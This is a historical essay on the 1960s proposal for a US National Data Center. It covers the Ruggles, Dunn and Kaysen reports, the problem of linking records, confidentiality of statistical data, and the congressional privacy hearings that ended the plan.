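# The National Data Center debate of the 1960s and the governance of automated information systems

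## Federal records and computers before 1965

In 1965, a committee of American economists proposed a National Data Center, a federal facility that would bring together the government's machine-readable statistics for research. Members of Congress and nearly all of the press took it for the beginning of a file on every citizen, and the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, shelved the plan. The alarm continued after that, and *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a history written at the Census Bureau, follows it through to the Privacy Act of 1974.

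### Three kinds of record

Governments keep records about people for different reasons. An administrative record, such as a tax return, lets an agency run a program or settle a transaction with someone. An intelligence record, such as a security clearance file, supports a judgment about a person's character or loyalty, and much of it comes from informants and investigators. A statistical record, such as one household's answers in a census sample, helps describe a population, and officials should not use it against the household that supplied it.

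These definitions come from the privacy scholar Alan Westin, as adopted in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the 1973 report of an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The committee summarized administrative records as public, intelligence records as secret and statistical records as anonymous. These labels fit only loosely, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did not publish individual returns, and a personnel file is part administrative and part intelligence. The committee also described a tradition that agencies should hold the three types separately, use each for its own purpose, and move data between them only under controlled conditions. In practice, statisticians could draw on administrative files, but nobody was to use a statistical record to run a program or investigate a person.

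Statisticians could not do their work without this separation. HEW's committee traced it to the eighteenth century, when governments revived the national census and found that people would accept a head count but resisted questions about income and family life. To get answers, governments agreed not to use what people told the census taker to punish or embarrass them, an arrangement that works only while people trust it. Robert Burgess, director of the Census Bureau, wrote in a 1957 letter quoted by Kraus that if looser disclosure rules lowered the quality of the statistics, "no one would be harmed more than the research people themselves."

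People who had worked under this rule for decades stopped noticing it. In *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, an MIT thesis that draws on interviews with eight of the people involved, Yorsz (1976) argues that the center's proponents hardly wrote about the distinction because it was implicit in everything they wrote. When a House subcommittee asked in 1966 why the proposals never mentioned privacy, Raymond Bowman, who ran the Budget Bureau's statistical standards office, answered that the system was "so imbued with the notion that you do not reveal information" about individuals that nobody had brought it up.

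Outsiders had no reason to know any of this. A member of Congress saw names in a government file and was more likely to judge federal discretion by the IRS, whose record on disclosure Yorsz calls abysmal, than by the Census Bureau, whose record was excellent. Ignorance of the custom was only part of the problem, because outside the Census Bureau much of the protection rested on custom rather than law. As late as 1973, HEW's committee was asking Congress for a law to shield statistical and research data from compulsory disclosure. The tradition was not always described as absolute, either. In the passage that Yorsz quotes, Westin wrote that statistical records about identifiable people "are not used" for administrative or intelligence purposes. HEW's committee repeated the sentence two years later but added the word "generally".

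### Cards, tape and linked files

A punched card stores a record as a pattern of holes that a machine can sort and count. Herman Hollerith developed the first machine-tabulated cards for the 1890 census, and federal agencies relied on them for the next sixty years. The cards took up so much space that agencies threw out old ones to make room for new ones. Often, only the one or two tables that an agency had chosen to compile from a survey remained.

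The Univac I computer, developed for the Census Bureau in the early 1950s, made records easier to keep and share, mostly because it used magnetic tape. One reel held the contents of more than 100,000 punched cards. An agency could now keep everything it collected and give a copy to another agency without moving a roomful of cards. Computers also processed records faster. The 1960 population census took a few months to process, when the older methods might have taken several years.

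Cheap storage and fast machines made it practical to work with microdata, in which each row describes one person, household or firm, rather than only with totals and averages. Yorsz gives an example from tax policy. Analysts used to estimate the effect of a change in the tax law from aggregate tables. With a computer, they could recompute each return in a sample of 100,000 under the proposed law, which showed whose taxes would rise and whose would fall as well as the change in revenue. In the 1960s the Census Bureau began to release microdata to outside researchers, starting with a 1-in-1,000 sample of the long-form records from the 1960 census. The economists who proposed the center cited the bureau's sample data as evidence that leaving out detailed geography was enough to make a record untraceable.

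One agency's microdata contain only the information that agency collected. To study anything beyond that, a researcher has to join entries about the same person from different files, which is called record linkage. Yorsz gives the example of an economist who wants to know what multiple of its yearly income a family spends on a home, at various income levels. Agency A has a tape with the names, addresses and incomes of everyone in a city, and Agency B has names, addresses and house values. Suppose three families earn $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000 and own houses worth $15,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The two agencies' totals would give a ratio of about 1.9, but they would not show that the poorest family's house is worth three times its income and the richest family's only one and a half times.

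The economist doesn't care who these families are, but both files must carry names or other identifiers until they are matched, and longer if someone may want to add a third file later. While the identifiers remain, whoever holds the matched file can see each family's income and house value. An investigator compiling a dossier, a file that gathers information about one named person from many sources, would match records in the same way and differ only in how they used the result. Most of the later argument about the center came from this similarity, and both sides had reasonable positions.

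Linking records was also difficult. Suppose two tapes each list two men named John Smith. A program can discard their records, or it can pair them arbitrarily and sometimes attach one man's income to the other man's house. Addresses help match the records unless the men have moved. The same person may also appear as Jim Smith, Jimmy Smith and Jimmy S. Smith. Yorsz asks the reader to imagine these problems with 2,000 files instead of two.

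Records about a person in different files are much easier to combine if every file identifies that person by the same number, and by the 1960s the Social Security number was becoming that number. The Social Security Act of 1935 had made the federal government collect personal information on a scale new to Americans, and EDP Analyzer (1975), a computing newsletter, recalled strong fears from the start about how officials might use it. The number spread anyway. According to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), taxpayers had to start putting it on their returns soon after the IRS adopted computer procedures in 1963. From then on, tax and Social Security files identified people by the same number. HEW's committee later thought that assembling dossiers this way was "a more difficult technical feat than most laymen realize", but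 still wanted to curtail the number's spread until strong safeguards were in place.

### A scattered statistical system

The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Department of Agriculture produced the most federal statistics, but many other agencies collected figures alongside their main work, in whatever format suited their own tables. By 1965 the agencies held roughly 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, with no common catalog.

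Federal statistical work was becoming more scattered. In 1934 the three largest agencies accounted for 92% of federal spending on major statistical programs. Their share was 78% by the late 1940s and 60% by 1966. Spending was modest, at about $67 million for all the principal programs in fiscal 1961. Yorsz attributes the scatter to the growth of government itself. A new program usually needed data that no existing file contained, so Congress or the department had the agency running the program collect it. Later proposals to move that work to a central office drew the objection, often a fair one, that a central office would serve the program less well.

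For more than a century, reformers had recommended centralizing federal statistics. The House commissioned the first study of federal statistics in 1844, and partly as a result Congress created a Bureau of Statistics in the Treasury in 1866. Commissions in 1903 and 1908 urged more centralization, without effect. In 1922 the Bureau of Efficiency advised Congress to concentrate nearly all nonadministrative statistics in one bureau, because users could not get at the data, overlapping surveys burdened respondents, and the system cost too much. Congress took no action. The economists of 1965 made much the same complaints about access.

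Coordination was somewhat more successful than centralization. In 1933 a committee of statisticians and social scientists persuaded the Roosevelt administration to create a Central Statistical Board, which could advise agencies but not command them. The board moved into the Budget Bureau in 1940 as the Division of Statistical Standards, and the Federal Reports Act of 1942 gave it the power to forbid needlessly complex forms and unnecessary questions, assign a job to a particular agency, and compel agencies to share their data with one another. The power to compel sharing went some way toward what the data center's proponents wanted, but agencies had collected much of their data on the understanding that no other agency would see it. After the Korean War, the division's staff also fell from sixty to fewer than forty. A 1948 review for the first Hoover Commission, by the economists F. C. Mills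 and Clarence Long, had again recommended centralizing the statistical work itself, again with little result.

Federal statisticians were not much troubled by this history. They thought, with some justification, that American official statistics were as good as any in the world, and many of them attributed the recurring calls for a central office to a taste for tidiness. So they had little reason to pay attention when a new group of economists made the familiar complaint. But computers had made the complaint more important. While data were on cards, a second agency could seldom afford to reuse them, and the main result of scattering them among agencies was some duplicated effort. Once a computer could match two agencies' tapes, incompatible formats and promises of confidentiality became obstacles to research. The same obstacles hindered anyone who wanted to compile a dossier, and Yorsz counts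 the disorder of the bureaucracy among the best protections that privacy had.

### Privacy disputes and the demand for data

By the time the economists made their proposal, Congress had spent years considering other intrusions on privacy. Wiretaps are nearly as old as the telegraph, and legislators had argued about them through the first half of the century without settling much. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights held hearings on wiretapping and eavesdropping between 1958 and 1961. Police began using lie detectors in the late 1920s. After the Second World War, private and public employers adopted them too, and labor unions objected. Personality tests gained respectability through military use in both world wars, then spread to schools, companies and government offices. The first organized complaints came from conservative groups, who feared that the tests would produce conformity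 among schoolchildren. Other groups soon objected that the tests were unreliable and infringed individual rights.

By mid-1966 three congressional subcommittees were looking into invasions of privacy, according to Time's July essay *In Defense of Privacy*. Senator Edward Long of Missouri was investigating bugging and wiretapping by government agencies. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina was examining psychological testing, including a common questionnaire that asked people to mark statements such as "I brood a great deal" true or false. Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey had looked into lie detectors and the interception of mail. Several agencies had already curbed such practices. The Civil Service had abolished its personality tests, the IRS had promised to stop bugging rooms where taxpayers talked with their lawyers, and the Post Office had walled up the peepholes through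 which its agents watched employees in locker rooms and toilets. These cases gave legislators grounds to doubt agencies' assurances about their own conduct.

Popular books fed the same mood. *The Beginnings of the End of Privacy* (Igo 2015) lists exposés starting with *The Eavesdroppers* in 1959 and including Vance Packard's bestseller *The Naked Society* in 1964. Files were an early part of the worry. A writer in *Life* magazine remarked in 1964 that most Americans knew someone kept a dossier on them, but that "few people have any notion of the extent of this dossier-keeping". Computers were not yet central to the argument. The House subcommittee on census and government statistics held three days of hearings on the government's data-processing equipment in October 1962, but the privacy investigators worked elsewhere.

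Meanwhile, the government's need for data kept growing. New Deal programs had needed data for planning and budgeting, and as the federal government tied more grants to the characteristics of local populations, it needed detailed data on those characteristics. University researchers wanted more data as well. In 1959 the Budget Bureau told agencies to meet outside requests as fully as they could, mainly by running special tabulations and, where those would not do, by letting researchers work with raw materials inside the agency. By 1964 an advisory committee of the American Economic Association was complaining to the Census Bureau that special tabulations cost more than most university researchers could pay, and it suggested data centers at selected universities.

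The planners of the 1960s social programs on poverty, education, health and the cities wanted to follow households and neighborhoods over time and see how one circumstance affected another, which national totals could not show. The data they needed generally already existed, but different agencies held it in incompatible formats and had often promised to keep it confidential.

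## The data center proposals of 1965 and 1966

Academic economists were the first to ask for a central facility that would get around these obstacles. The House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy held hearings in June 1965, six months before the White House announced anything about federal statistics, according to *The Federal Data Center*, a Library of Congress study (Chartrand, 1968). *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives a common version of the story that leaves out the economists and mistakenly says the House set up the subcommittee because President Johnson proposed a "National Data Bank" in 1965 as part of the Great Society, his program of social reform.

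The December 1965 announcement concerned a task force to study how the government stored its statistics and made them available. Johnson sent Congress no plan for a center, and nobody introduced a bill to create one. The common account that he proposed a center has some basis. Charles Schultze, director of the Budget Bureau, wrote to him in November 1965 about planning for a federal data center, and Kraus quotes Schultze's argument that it would make planning for the Great Society programs more effective. By then economists had been discussing the problem for six years.

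### The Ruggles committee

Richard Ruggles, who headed Yale's economics department, was also a consultant to the Ford Foundation, studying what held economic research back. He found that economists could not keep up with their own literature and were unhappy with the quality and availability of federal statistics. According to Yorsz, the foundation then offered the American Economic Association money for a journal of abstracts and for a group that would tell the government what data economists needed. The association started the journal, which later became the *Journal of Economic Literature*. It was not set up to advise the government on data, so it passed that job to the Social Science Research Council, a private body that supports research across the social sciences.

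The council brought social scientists and federal officials together in December 1960 and found that the disciplines wanted different things. It therefore narrowed the question to economic data in machine-readable form and gave it to a committee under Ruggles. From 1962 to 1964 the committee visited agencies and asked what data each one kept and who could use it.

Its April 1965 report contained the first count of the government's data, the 100 million cards and 30,000 tapes, with more than 600 sets of data from 20 agencies. A standard card has 80 columns with one character in each, so 100 million cards could hold 8 billion characters. If a tape held as much as 100,000 cards, the low end of Yorsz's figure, it held 8 million characters, and 30,000 tapes could hold 240 billion. The total capacity would be about 248 billion characters, 97% of it on tape.

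The tape figure is the least certain part of the estimate. If the average reel held half as much, the total falls to 128 billion characters, and some tapes probably duplicated cards, which would lower it further. At one byte per character, the larger total is 248 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. Divided among the 194 million Americans of 1965, it comes to about 1,300 characters each, or 16 punched cards. Much of the inventory described farms, firms and foreign trade, so the average amount about each person was smaller.

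The condition of the data was a bigger problem than its size. Agencies that found errors while preparing a table often corrected them in that table but left them on the tape. Many also failed to record a tape's layout or what its codes meant, so after a few years their own staff could not easily reuse it.

The committee asked the Budget Bureau to establish a data center immediately and to press agencies to preserve their data. It also wanted universities to set up an organization to coordinate scholars' requests. The center would have the authority to obtain a copy of any tape a federal agency produced, while the agency kept its own. Center staff would follow new statistical projects from the start and make sure each budget included money for a clean, documented tape. They would know the subject matter well enough to advise researchers, and would run analyses for them at cost. Ruggles compared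 the center to the Library of Congress, which tries to cover its field systematically instead of waiting for requests.

The report described the center in fewer than two pages, and the committee did not specify which data it would hold or which department would run it. Yorsz does find a clear philosophy behind this outline: Ruggles thought that the government should, as far as possible, combine its records on individual people and businesses in a single integrated file for statistical use. The one great file that critics later imagined therefore had a basis in the plan.

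Probably few people read the report in its original form. When a librarian looked for it decades later, only three libraries in the country listed a copy, according to Free Government Information's *Ruggles report on preservation and use of economic data liberated!*. Congress reprinted it in 1966 as an appendix to the hearings on the center, so many readers would have first seen it there, alongside testimony about invasion of privacy.

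### Dunn's service center

In May 1965, the Budget Bureau hired Edgar Dunn to review the proposal. Dunn worked at Resources for the Future, a research organization in Washington, and had overseen the Census Bureau's programs as a Commerce Department official. He did the review part-time over about six months, and it cost less than $12,000.

Dunn agreed with Ruggles about what was wrong with federal statistics but proposed a different remedy. "Record association is the paramount need," he wrote, using his term for record linkage. Moving files into one building does not make them easier to link. If one agency classifies a bakery as a manufacturer and another as a shop, their tapes are hard to combine wherever they are stored. Dunn wanted common standards for designing and maintaining files, and a staff with the equipment to process them. Once agencies followed the standards, the center could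 borrow the tapes it needed for a job and return them. It would keep only files that researchers used constantly, or that had historical value and might otherwise disappear. He proposed calling it the National Data Service Center, to emphasize service.

Dunn also gave the first cost estimates, which he called very rough. A reference service to tell users what data existed would take about five years to develop, at $2 million a year. A full archive of about 20,000 reels would cost $3 million to $3.5 million over three to five years. Special tabulations and other services would cost $1 million to $2 million a year at first and eventually about $10 million. Together, these would cost $3.6 million to $5.2 million a year in the early years, or 5% to 8% of what the government spent on its principal statistical programs in fiscal 1961.

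He thought the Budget Bureau could begin at once, under its existing authority, with about 9,000 of the 20,000 reels. Rudolph Mendelssohn of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified tapes that were already fairly clean, and estimated that the government could assemble them within a year for about $260,000, or $29 a reel. The other 11,000 reels would have cost the remaining $2.7 million to $3.2 million, or roughly $250 to $295 each. The starting set would have provided 45% of the archive for under a tenth of the total cost because the agencies had already cleaned those tapes.

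The list of tapes was more troublesome than the price. Chartrand itemizes the starting set as follows:

| Source | Reels |
|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service | 5,300 |
| Social Security | 1,900 |
| Census housing data | 750 |
| Census current population data | 375 |
| Labor Statistics, consumer expenditure survey | 43 |
| Labor Statistics, hours, earnings and turnover | 36 |
| Total | 8,404 |

The total is about 600 short of 9,000. Yorsz adds two reels of national income accounts and presents his list as examples, so smaller files and rounding probably explain the shortfall.

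Tax and Social Security tapes, which held administrative records, made up 7,200 of the 8,404 reels, or 86%. Statistical surveys accounted for only about one reel in seven. At 8 million characters a reel, the tax tapes could hold about 600 characters for each of the roughly 67 million individual returns filed for 1965. The reel counts don't show whether the tapes covered every return or only samples, or how many concerned businesses. Still, a member of Congress who saw the list could reasonably ask why a statistical center should begin with everyone's tax records.

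Dunn explained only later that he had wanted to save these tapes before agencies erased them, and then decide which were worth keeping. His report did not make this clear. It seemed to propose collecting 9,000 tapes immediately and more later, much like Ruggles's center, and most people thought the two men were proposing the same thing. The Budget Bureau acted on neither of Dunn's immediate recommendations, the common standards and the 9,000 tapes. Bowman, at the bureau's statistical standards office, was cautious by temperament and had shown little interest in the project.

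### The Kaysen task force

Morris Hansen, the Census Bureau's chief statistician, opposed a large center on technical grounds. He had worked with very large files and thought the economists underestimated the cost of matching them record by record, even where the formats agreed. Ruggles suspected a different motive, since a center outside the Census Bureau would have reduced the bureau's standing. The two explanations could both be true. Ruggles persuaded Schultze to appoint a third group, chaired by the economist Carl Kaysen, with Ruggles among its six members. Yorsz, who interviewed Ruggles, calls him the principal author of the group's report. If so, the third report was hardly an independent check on the first.

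Bowman told the task force in January 1966 that the center should be autonomous and should not collect data from the public. The members soon widened their subject to the whole federal statistical system. In their report, dated October 1966, they gave the center eight functions. It would:

1. keep an inventory of all available government data;
2. set and enforce uniform standards of disclosure;
3. do similar work for data from state and local governments;
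4. assemble and integrate federal data and preserve them in usable form;
5. set standards for future data collection, so that researchers could make the most of administrative records and link one body of data to another;
6. provide researchers with a place to work on the data;
7. develop the necessary hardware and software;
8. write the rules, and set the charges, for researchers outside government.

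The fourth of these was broad. The task force wanted "all large-scale systematic bodies" of demographic, economic and social data in a single facility, including data that agencies generated while running their programs. This repeated Ruggles's design. According to Yorsz, the task force ignored the technical objections from Dunn and Hansen.

It also proposed a new official, the Director of the Federal Statistical System, in the Executive Office of the President. The center, the Census Bureau and Bowman's office would report to this director. The members praised the Census Bureau's work on integrating data but thought that this work would always come second to the bureau's regular surveys. They also complained of "inter-agency jealousies and rivalries". An earlier version had put the Bureau of Labor Statistics under the director as well. Bowman told Schultze in July that this made "no sense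 at all", and the task force dropped it.

Yorsz thinks the academics wanted an independent center because it would answer mainly to academic users. A center that had to borrow its tapes would depend on the agencies that owned them, and a center inside an existing agency would have to follow its priorities. This is his inference, but it explains why the task force asked for both a large collection and a separate organization even though Dunn had argued that most of the collection was unnecessary. By the time the report came out, the summer's congressional hearings had already made the center politically hopeless.

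### How a request would have worked

Suppose an economist wanted to know whether people who work irregularly end up with less income from savings. Social Security had work histories, and the IRS had interest and dividends. Neither file could answer the question alone. The services that Ruggles and Dunn described imply roughly this sequence:

1. The economist sends the question to the center, where a specialist consults the inventory and identifies the two files.
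2. Staff take the tapes from the center's archive, or borrow them from the two agencies.
3. Programmers convert both files to a common format and sort them by Social Security number.
4. A computer reads the files together. Wherever the numbers agree, it writes a new record with that person's work history and investment income.
5. The computer groups the new records by work history and calculates the average investment income in each group.
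6. Staff check for groups so small that a figure could give away someone's income, and combine or remove them.
7. The economist receives a table and a bill.

A hypothetical example with four people shows why the records had to include identifying numbers. In the Social Security file, persons 1 and 2 worked in all forty quarters of the past ten years, and persons 3 and 4 worked in twenty. In the tax file, persons 1 to 4 received $400, $200, $50 and $30 in interest and dividends, respectively. Once a computer has matched the files by number, it can calculate that the steady workers received an average of $300 and the irregular workers $40.

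If each agency had removed the numbers before sending its tape, the economist would still know that the four people averaged $170 and that half of them had worked steadily. But there are 24 ways to pair four work histories with four incomes, and the steady workers' average could be anything from $40 to $300 depending on the pairing. Matching the records requires an identifier that singles out one individual, though it doesn't have to be a name.

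The economist's table contains no individuals at all, but the file from step 4 does. A real run would have been messier, since a married couple could file one tax return and have two Social Security numbers. Nor could the center readily erase the identifiers after step 4, since its purpose was to keep adding files. (Whether it could have protected people's identities in other ways is a separate question, and a technical one.)

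### What the reports provided on confidentiality

Representative Gallagher's subcommittee was not quite fair when it asked Bowman why the proposals never mentioned privacy. All the proponents wrote about disclosure, but mainly as an obstacle to researchers' access to data.

The Ruggles committee acknowledged that no agency should break its pledge of confidentiality, but listed the resulting restrictions among the problems of the existing system. Few agencies apart from the IRS and the Census Bureau could afford to prepare safe summaries for outsiders, and agencies' refusal to show each other their records prevented many interesting analyses. The center would solve these problems by doing the analysis itself, under one disclosure policy, and releasing only totals or results. Where researchers needed individual records, the committee thought it was "often possible to disguise the information",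 as the Census Bureau did in its samples.

Dunn briefly discussed what he called the disclosure problem. He observed that the rules were becoming stricter and that few people understood that researchers who wanted microdata had no interest in the particular respondent. He included "disclosure by-passing" among the center's services, meaning that the center would process sensitive records internally and release only output that identified no one (steps 4 to 7 above). In a technical appendix, specialists from the National Bureau of Standards proposed that staff audit material for confidentiality before releasing it. They acknowledged that this raised "complex and difficult issues" but were sure that mathematics and computer science could resolve them.

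Dunn's most consequential provision was a new law that, in Chartrand's summary, would relieve agencies of certain disclosure restrictions when they passed data to the center, and could transfer to the center their duty to protect the data. Without it, the center might never have been able to combine IRS and Social Security tapes. But the agency that asked the questions had made the promise of confidentiality, so people who had trusted the Census Bureau would now depend on an institution that did not yet exist.

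The Kaysen task force finished after the hearings and said more about privacy. It listed safeguards for respondents' privacy among its goals, proposed that the center enforce disclosure standards, and limited access to what the disclosure laws allowed. Its members agreed unanimously that nobody should be able to use the data in a way that violated an individual's right to privacy. Kaysen added a two-page annex on privacy and warned the Budget Bureau that it might need toning down because he "kind of got mad at Gallagher". In the annex, the task force cited the law that protects census answers, denied any intention of creating dossiers, and argued that the threat to privacy "can be met best by congressional action". It suggested that Congress set a general standard for disclosing information about individuals, and said Congress could readily distinguish social and economic data from the contents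 of a personnel or police file.

That division of labor was reasonable, but it left the main protection to a statute that nobody had drafted. The practical measures in all three reports applied mostly to data leaving the center. They did much less to settle who inside the center could see a matched file, or what would happen if another agency demanded it. The proponents assumed the center would adopt the Census Bureau's procedures.

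The Budget Bureau later described a much smaller center than the single facility for all large-scale data that the task force had proposed. In August 1967, ten months after that proposal, Charles Zwick, then the bureau's assistant director, told the American Bar Association that the center would not collect data or hold investigative files. It would keep an inventory, hold information on a sample of people and businesses rather than all of them, and give users summaries and the results of analyses. Most Americans would not have been in its files, but the center would still have needed an identifier on every record it meant to match.

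## The congressional hearings and the end of the proposal, 1966 to 1970

Congress took up the center before the Kaysen task force had finished its report. In the summer of 1966, the center's defenders had only the Ruggles and Dunn reports, and Ruggles and Dunn disagreed about how much data it should hold.

### Dunn before Senator Long, June 1966

The center first came up in an inquiry into bugging and wiretapping. Senator Edward Long's Subcommittee on Administrative Practice and Procedure held hearings for five days in June 1966. Edgar Dunn, the only witness on the center, testified for a few hours. According to Kraus, he played down privacy and talked about the public good the center would do.

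On June 16, the last day of the hearings, Dunn wrote to Charles Zwick at the Budget Bureau and to Kaysen about the personal privacy "flap", saying he didn't have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off". Two sets of remarks in the Congressional Record, both listed by Chartrand, may help explain it. Long's remarks in the Senate on May 9 appeared under the title "The ultimate big brother", and Representative Frank Horton of New York questioned the plan on June 14. On June 24 Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, asserted in the Los Angeles Times that the center would give the White House the power of a police state. All of this came a month before the hearings usually credited with raising the alarm.

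### Gallagher's three days, July 1966

The members of Representative Gallagher's Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy were Gallagher, Horton and Benjamin Rosenthal, also of New York. Gallagher opened on July 26 by saying that he wanted "a climate of concern", which he hoped would lead to guidelines that protected privacy and still let government run efficiently and scholars do their research. But the thought of everyone's records "neatly bundled together into one compact package" appalled him, and he said that storing them this way struck at the idea of "forgive and forget", because "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". Rosenthal admitted to "intense apprehension". Horton feared that computers would choose people's schooling, their jobs "and even the girl we marry".

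Explanations of why Gallagher cared so much are partly guesswork. Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, thinks Gallagher understood the danger because J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had violated his own privacy for years. Yorsz notes, "for the record", that Gallagher received a two-year prison sentence for income tax evasion in 1973, but acknowledges that personal reasons may have played no part in his concern.

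The witnesses on the first day were Vance Packard, author of *The Naked Society*, and Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale. Packard listed the records a person leaves behind, from birth certificates and school grades to the inventories that moving companies make of household goods. He argued that officials did not need bad motives to combine these records, and that if Big Brother came to the United States, he might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". This argument was awkward for the proponents, whose case for the center rested largely on efficiency.

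Reich talked about the evaluation forms he filled out for students. A graduate school that receives his opinion as one of a few items reads it carefully. The student may get a chance to answer, and the school can call Reich and ask what he meant. In a central file, he thought, people would accept the same opinion without question, perhaps without the student ever seeing it. If someone had once called the student bad, that judgment would still be in the file ten years later, when nobody would otherwise have thought to ask. Another example at the hearings was a man with a few speeding tickets or unpaid parking fines, whom a central file might list as having a criminal record, with no explanation of the charges.

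Nobody had proposed putting letters of recommendation or parking fines in the center, but there was no published list of what would be excluded. The members had also just read about a computer system that made decisions about people. Three days before the hearings, John Macy, chairman of the Civil Service Commission, had described his agency's computers in the Saturday Review. They scheduled and graded examinations, put the results into envelopes and searched personnel records for the best man for a job. Macy was proud of the system, but Gallagher, Packard and Reich took it as a sign that officials were handing human decisions to machines.

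Raymond Bowman of the Budget Bureau testified for the whole morning of July 27. He never strongly endorsed the center, and he had come poorly prepared. He was unsure of Dunn's cost estimates, could not name all the agencies that would use the center, and did not seem to know about the list of 9,000 tapes. He said that the center would hold no intelligence records, but he gave no examples of files it would take or refuse. He was counting on a new law with heavy penalties, like the one that covered the Census Bureau, to protect the data. He said "I am very sorry" after explaining that nobody had thought privacy needed discussing.

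Bowman also tried to explain that there was no finished proposal for Congress to judge. His argument had some merit, but the members had reason to doubt it because Dunn had written that the Budget Bureau could probably start collecting tapes with its contingency funds, which meant it would not have to ask Congress first. According to Yorsz, this became a sore point.

Ruggles and Dunn testified together that afternoon. Ruggles spent much of his time explaining why the center could not strip names and numbers from its records, since many of the congressmen thought that leaving them in turned a statistical file into an intelligence file. He persuaded the members that matching records required identifiers, but this strengthened his opponent's case, because Gallagher then pointed out how much danger it created for privacy. Dunn tried to separate statistical systems from intelligence systems by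 their output, since the first describe groups and the second report on individuals. The distinction was sound, but it did not address the members' worry about the records inside the center. Dunn also conceded that a determined intruder could always get in, but thought that a well-designed center would be so hard to break into that the intruder would look elsewhere.

On the last day the subcommittee heard two computer specialists, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, who said that safeguards could make a break-in expensive but not impossible. In the transcript excerpts in *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), Horton tells Baran he does not think Congress has enough technical information to protect people, and Baran agrees. The final witness, Robert Gallati, explained how the New York State Identification and Intelligence System,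 which he directed, worked. His system already existed, but that summer's editorials were about the proposed National Data Center.

Yorsz notes that nobody asked the witnesses from outside the executive branch how the center might improve federal statistics. The four who offered opinions on it, Packard, Reich, Baran and Squires, were all critical. The hearings were good at finding dangers but were never set up to compare them with the benefits.

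### Press, pulpit and mail

Newspapers covered the hearings heavily and nearly always took Gallagher's side. The Christian Science Monitor was "frankly repelled", and the New York Times wrote of "the Orwellian nightmare". A writer in the Chicago Sentinel imagined the center producing lists of Zionists, integrationists, pacifists, Seventh Day Adventists or Roman Catholics at the push of a button. Of the papers Yorsz surveyed, only the Wall Street Journal ran an article in favor of the center, and its editors then asked Congress to get rid of the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus".

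The Journal nonetheless made one of the more careful arguments. It did not expect many officials to abuse the center. But some agencies had already harassed people and businesses or spied on them electronically, and the Journal thought citizens should rely on laws rather than on officials' restraint. The center's proponents could have agreed with most of this, since Kaysen's task force was about to ask Congress for such a law.

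Clergymen also took part in the debate. In a September 1966 sermon at Washington Cathedral, Canon Michael Hamilton said that no system was absolutely safe, because evil men might take it over and dismantle its safeguards. He still wanted the country to proceed cautiously, since giving up would mean losing faith in its political system. Rabbi Norman Lamm, in a 1967 article, found no technical objection to the center in Jewish law but thought it went against the whole spirit of that law. He expected that once the center existed, people would keep adding facts to it, whether or not anyone needed them. Lamm's concern about this habitual collection was closer to Gallagher's own view than Hamilton's fear of a tyrant was.

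Citizens wrote to Congress, the Budget Bureau and the President. A nun in Michigan complained to her representative about the "Computer dossier data bank", and a man in Illinois told Johnson that lost or inaccurate records could accidentally harm people. The Daughters of the American Revolution resolved in 1967 against an "information reservoir on every American citizen", although by then the Budget Bureau's director had agreed to leave most citizens out of it. Editorials and letters are a poor measure of what most people thought, and Yorsz infers wide public support for Gallagher only if "the press is any reflection of popular sentiment".

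### Gallagher's argument and the proponents' replies

In August 1966 Gallagher reported on the hearings. He listed what the center might come to hold: tax, census and credit records, health data, school records, even police files. He accepted that the Budget Bureau did not intend to compile dossiers. His concern was "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", with pressure growing to put in more information about people. In April 1967, speaking at a computer conference in Atlantic City, he named five threats:

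1. errors in the data;
2. distortion of information by malfunctioning machines;
3. misuse by people who work with the data;
4. misuse by people who reach the data from a distance;
5. violations of the rules on confidentiality.

Errors and malfunctions do little harm in a statistical table. If a clerk overstates one income by $10,000 in a sample of 1,000 people, the average rises by $10. The same mistake can do serious harm to the person concerned if an official uses the record to decide on a loan or a job. The seriousness of these two threats therefore depended on Gallagher's larger argument that the center's purpose would change. The proponents were weakest on snooping by staff, intrusion from outside and broken promises of confidentiality, which did not depend on such a change because even a purely statistical center would hold matched records with identifiers on them.

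Dunn replied first, in a talk to the Mensa society in New York in October 1966, which The American Statistician printed the following February. He agreed that his scant discussion of privacy had been "a gigantic oversight", but said in his defense that he had written for federal statisticians, who took the protection of privacy as "a given condition". A year after the hearings he was less apologetic and told another committee that the concern was "misplaced". He said officials would be much less tempted to use a statistical system for intelligence purposes than people supposed.

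The Budget Bureau's later promise to hold only samples made Dunn's claim more convincing. If the center had kept 1 record in 1,000, the rate of the Census Bureau's 1960 sample, an investigator would have had a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular person. Dunn's own list of tapes had included no such safeguard.

Kaysen answered in *The Public Interest* in the spring of 1967 that his colleagues had taken on a "totally unglamorous task" and had never expected a controversy. He thought the dangers were unlikely enough that the benefits of better knowledge of economic and social life outweighed them. Both he and Gallagher were making forecasts with little evidence. Kaysen's best evidence was the Census Bureau's record. Herman Miller, who ran its population division, wrote in 1968 that there had never been a scandal over misuse of census records. But that was the record of one bureau, and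 the center would have been a new institution.

Ruggles told the Joint Economic Committee's statistics subcommittee in 1967 that people feared the misuse of information more than its existence, and that where agencies had flagrantly abused their files, centralizing them could protect privacy better. A Senate survey of agencies' files gave his argument some support, finding that some of their confidentiality rules were meaningless or unenforced. Centralizing the files under one strict set of rules could have improved on this, but a single failure would then have exposed far more. Neither side tried to work out which effect was larger.

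### The hearings of 1967 and 1968

Kaysen's report of October 1966 did not quiet the criticism. Gallagher wrote to Charles Schultze, the Budget Bureau's director, that it was a superficial rehash and that Americans "deserved something better" after nearly eleven months of work at public expense. Kaysen found the criticism "really pretty annoying". In March 1967 Gallagher told the House that Schultze needed to look into several matters, including whether centralization was worth its cost and whether the panels that had reported on the center represented the public interest. The second question was fair, since the task force consisted of five academics and one man from a statistics company.

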